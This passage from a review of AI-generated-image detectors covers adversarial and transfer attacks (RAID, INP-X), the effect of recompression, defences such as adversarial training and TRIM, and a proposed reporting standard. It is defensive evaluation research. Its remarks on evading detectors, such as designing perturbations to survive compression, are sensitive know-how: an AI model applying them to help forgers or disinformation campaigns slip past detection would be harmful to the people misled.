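*Nearly Solved?* (Levy and Liebmann, 2024), a student course paper, describes an attack that needs no practice model and uses only the scores a detector returns. With a budget of 10/255 and about a thousand queries per batch of images, it succeeded about 70% of the time against the patch-based detector of Cavia and colleagues and about 30% against one built on CLIP. Both detectors were already poor on clean images, so this is weak evidence. Still, in RAID the patch-based detector resisted transferred changes better than the CLIP-based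 ones did, so robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that reconstruction-based detectors such as DIRE remain highly vulnerable to transferred attacks when the attacker knows neither the target's training data nor its method. These detectors all rely on the same principle, which gives attackers a common weakness to exploit.

#### Recompression may undo the changes

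Websites recompress images, which could destroy an attacker's carefully prepared changes. The last column of the first table shows the results after JPEG compression at quality 75. Compression reduced the loss for UnivFD from 86.5% to 45.2% but hardly helped the two ResNet-50 detectors. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels weakened the attacks more, with losses between 3% and 61%, but it also removed most of the images' detail.

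These figures include any harm that compression itself does to the detector, because Eddoubi and colleagues compared them with the AUC on uncompressed clean images. The attack alone may therefore cause a smaller loss. However, the researchers did not design the changes to survive compression, which a forger who expects an image to go through a website would have good reason to do.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tested three detectors on images from three generators. Adversarial changes to the images greatly reduced detection, even after realistic degradation. So although recompression weakens some attacks, developers can't count on it as a defence. It gives no protection against INP-X, whose images were already JPEG files.

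#### The changes may be visible

Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, left RAID out of their tests because its images looked degraded. Eddoubi and colleagues don't call RAID's changes imperceptible. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, their altered images averaged 0.85 at the smallest budget, 0.63 at the middle one and 0.47 at the largest. This is a good reason to give less weight to the largest budget. But even at the smallest, 8/255, the attack prepared on the other six detectors reduced the seventh's AUC by 48% to 94%, and a slightly grainy picture is unlikely to raise suspicion on social media.

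INP-X images look better than ordinary inpainted ones because most of the picture is untouched. Participants in a 153-person study recognised 63.8% of the ordinary inpainted images as edited and 56.2% of the INP-X images. A human reviewer would therefore be a poor substitute for the detector in these cases.

#### Accidental damage is far more common

Most fakes online have probably gone through compression and resizing, and few people bother to attack a detector. Suppose a detector catches a share $a$ of ordinary fakes and a share $b$ of deliberately altered ones, and that a share $q$ of all fakes are of the second kind. Overall it catches

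$$(1-q)\,a+q\,b$$

With $a=80\%$, $b=10\%$ and $q=1\%$, the result is 79.3%, so attacks hardly matter. Corruption tests are more useful for a company that wants to label most of the generated pictures on its website.

The calculation assumes that every missed fake is equally harmful and that $q$ is fixed, but both assumptions are probably wrong where detection has consequences. People who commit fraud or run disinformation campaigns have the most to gain from evading a detector, and they will try harder once banks or newspapers depend on it. If half the fakes were deliberately altered, the same detector would catch 45%. The objection is therefore strong for routine labelling but weak for evidence in a dispute.

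### Defences and what they cost

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, tried it on three collections of real faces and two of generated ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 detector was almost perfect on all five but had 0% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model. After adversarial training, accuracy under attack was between 71% and almost 100%. The main drawback was on one generated collection, SDFace, where accuracy on clean images fell from 99.98% to 82.5%.

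The detectors did much worse on faces from unfamiliar sources. The table shows the accuracy of detectors trained on only one collection of real faces and one of generated faces, neither of which is in the table.

| Test images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (real) | 94.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Selfie (real) | 41.4% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
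| SDFace (generated) | 86.9% | 99.4% | 64.5% |

Sun and colleagues present the 64.5% as an improvement, since the ordinary detector caught no attacked fakes. But the retrained detector also called 98% of CelebA's real photographs fake, so it flagged most unfamiliar faces whether or not they were real. With a different pair of training collections, it missed fakes instead, and the share of clean fakes it caught in one unfamiliar collection fell from 100% to 1.5%. Each collection was entirely real or entirely generated, so the network may have learned to recognise collections instead of signs of generation.

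Adversarial training can fail completely on more varied pictures. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied several versions of it to six detectors on two large datasets, and accuracy stayed around 50% with or without an attack. A ResNet-50 trained to tell dogs from cats did not fail this way. The researchers found that the detectors' internal features lose information about the correct label. This is probably because a detector that learns to ignore every change of 8 steps will also ignore many traces of generation, which are only a few steps strong.

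#### Reconstruction as a defence

Sun and colleagues also trained a version of DIRE, which relies on a diffusion model's reconstruction of the image. With adversarial training, it was at least 99.8% accurate on the five face collections, both with and without an attack, but required about twice as much computation.

Some of their other figures suggest that the attack was too weak. On one dataset outside the training data, this detector correctly classified 25.6% of clean images and 40.5% of attacked ones. On a set of non-face images, the figures were 57.0% and 99.4%. A worst-case attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. As printed, the attack algorithm doesn't account for the reconstruction step, which may be why the attack failed. Demchenko and colleagues found a vulnerability in other reconstruction-based detectors, which is another reason for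 doubt.

#### Checking the detector's confidence

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called TRIM, which leaves the detector as it is. They noticed that attacks with full access tend to make it unusually confident in its wrong answer, while attacks without access tend to leave it unusually uncertain. TRIM therefore works in two stages:

1. It measures the entropy of the detector's answer, and reverses the answer if the entropy is outside the normal range.
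2. Otherwise it randomly blurs, crops and mirrors the image, runs the detector again, and reverses the original answer if the two results differ too much.

TRIM has a second stage because an attacker who knows about the first can design an attack that produces normal confidence. TRIM improved on the best earlier defence by 33.9% on one dataset and 28.9% on the other, and it nearly preserved accuracy on clean images. But a false alarm turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Ordinary blur can change the answers of detectors that depend on fine detail, so the second stage needs testing on images that websites have already processed.

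#### Retraining on other evidence

Shahjahan and colleagues studied attacks that change what a generated picture shows, such as a person's expression, without adding noise. The attacker has no access to the target detector. Of seven detectors published in 2024 and 2025, six had accuracies between 49% and 66% on these images, and D³ had 81.9%. The researchers then gave D³ two more inputs, more detailed statistics of the picture's features and the noise left after removing its content. They retrained it without any attacked images, and its accuracy rose to 97.15%.

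It isn't clear how much of this gain is robustness to attack. The original D³ scored 80.8% on ordinary images from the same generator, slightly less than on the attacked ones, so it may have struggled with the generator rather than the attack. The retraining data included ordinary fakes from that generator, which could account for much of the improvement. The result also doesn't cover small optimised changes like those in RAID, which lowered the original D³'s AUC from 0.89 to 0.67. Shahjahan and colleagues warn that an attacker can test attacks on an adversarially trained detector and undo much of its advantage.

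The obvious remedy is to train on INP-X images. Nebioglu and colleagues did this with EfficientNet, a standard image network, and with B-Free. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is for INP-X images from an inpainting model not used in training.

| Detector and training | Usual inpainting | INP-X | INP-X, unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, usual images only | 95.2 | 56.7 | 54.1 |
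| EfficientNet, half INP-X | 88.8 | 68.1 | 57.8 |
| B-Free, as published | 97.4 | 81.1 | 54.9 |
| B-Free, retrained on half INP-X | 96.8 | 83.6 | 60.9 |

EfficientNet gained 11 points on INP-X and lost 6 on the usual images. B-Free's gain and loss were both smaller. Neither did much better than guessing on the unfamiliar inpainting model, so for now this defence works mainly against editing tools that the developer already knows.

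### Reporting the tests together

A developer who publishes only accuracy on clean images and a few corruption results leaves out the cases a forger would choose. Five tests together show much more about how a detector performs.

| Test | What a good result supports | What a bad result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | The detector can separate these real images from these generators' fakes | It isn't ready for the other tests |
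| Single corruptions | It withstands this kind of damage at this strength | This kind of damage hides or destroys the evidence it uses |
| Chained post-processing | It should work on images with a similar history | It is unreliable on images that people have shared |
| Transfer attacks | These prepared images did not defeat it | Someone without access can evade it |
| Attacks fitted to the detector | The best search so far failed within this budget | Someone with this much access can evade it |

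Structured edits such as INP-X belong in their own row among the post-processing tests. For both kinds of attack, the report should also give the attacker's access, the budget, the number of attempts and any later compression, so that claims can match the tests. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which introduces a new detector, limits its claims to the transfer attacks, reconstruction attacks and common degradations in its experiments, and excludes attacks fitted to the detector.

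The last two rows also provide a check on the fitted attack. An attacker with full access can also use the transferred images, so if a detector catches fewer fakes under a transfer attack than under a fitted one with the same budget, the fitted attack was too weak and its result is not evidence of robustness.

#### One false-positive rate for every row

The rows are comparable only if the detector uses the same threshold in all of them. The developer should set the threshold to flag a fixed share of real photographs, such as 1%, after ordinary processing, and shouldn't adjust it for each test, since a user can't know what has happened to an image. Each row should give the share of fakes caught and the share of real images flagged, which may differ from 1%.

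The right false-positive rate depends on how rare fakes are. Carlini and Farid used 5% and called it high. If one picture in a thousand is fake, a detector with that rate flags about 50 real photographs for every fake it could catch.

AUC can't replace this figure, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. If the scores of real and fake images follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with a false-positive rate $\alpha$ catches a share

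$$\Phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)$$

of the fakes. With $\alpha=1\%$, AUCs of 0.9974 and 0.9723, which the winner of the NTIRE 2026 challenge reached on clean and transformed images, would mean catching about 95% and 65%. Real scores seldom follow this pattern exactly, so developers should measure the share directly. This takes a fairly large test. Among 1,000 real photographs, a 1% rate means about 10 false alarms, give or take 3.

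Existing results cover part of such a report for Sightengine. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, it caught 86% of the usual inpainted images, 68% after JPEG compression and 12% of the INP-X versions. In the test of RAID's transferred changes, it caught none of 50 fakes and flagged none of 50 real photographs, though 50 photographs are too few to confirm a 1% false-positive rate. There are still no results for attacks fitted to the detector. Outsiders could only approximate that test through repeated queries, whereas the company could run it with full access.
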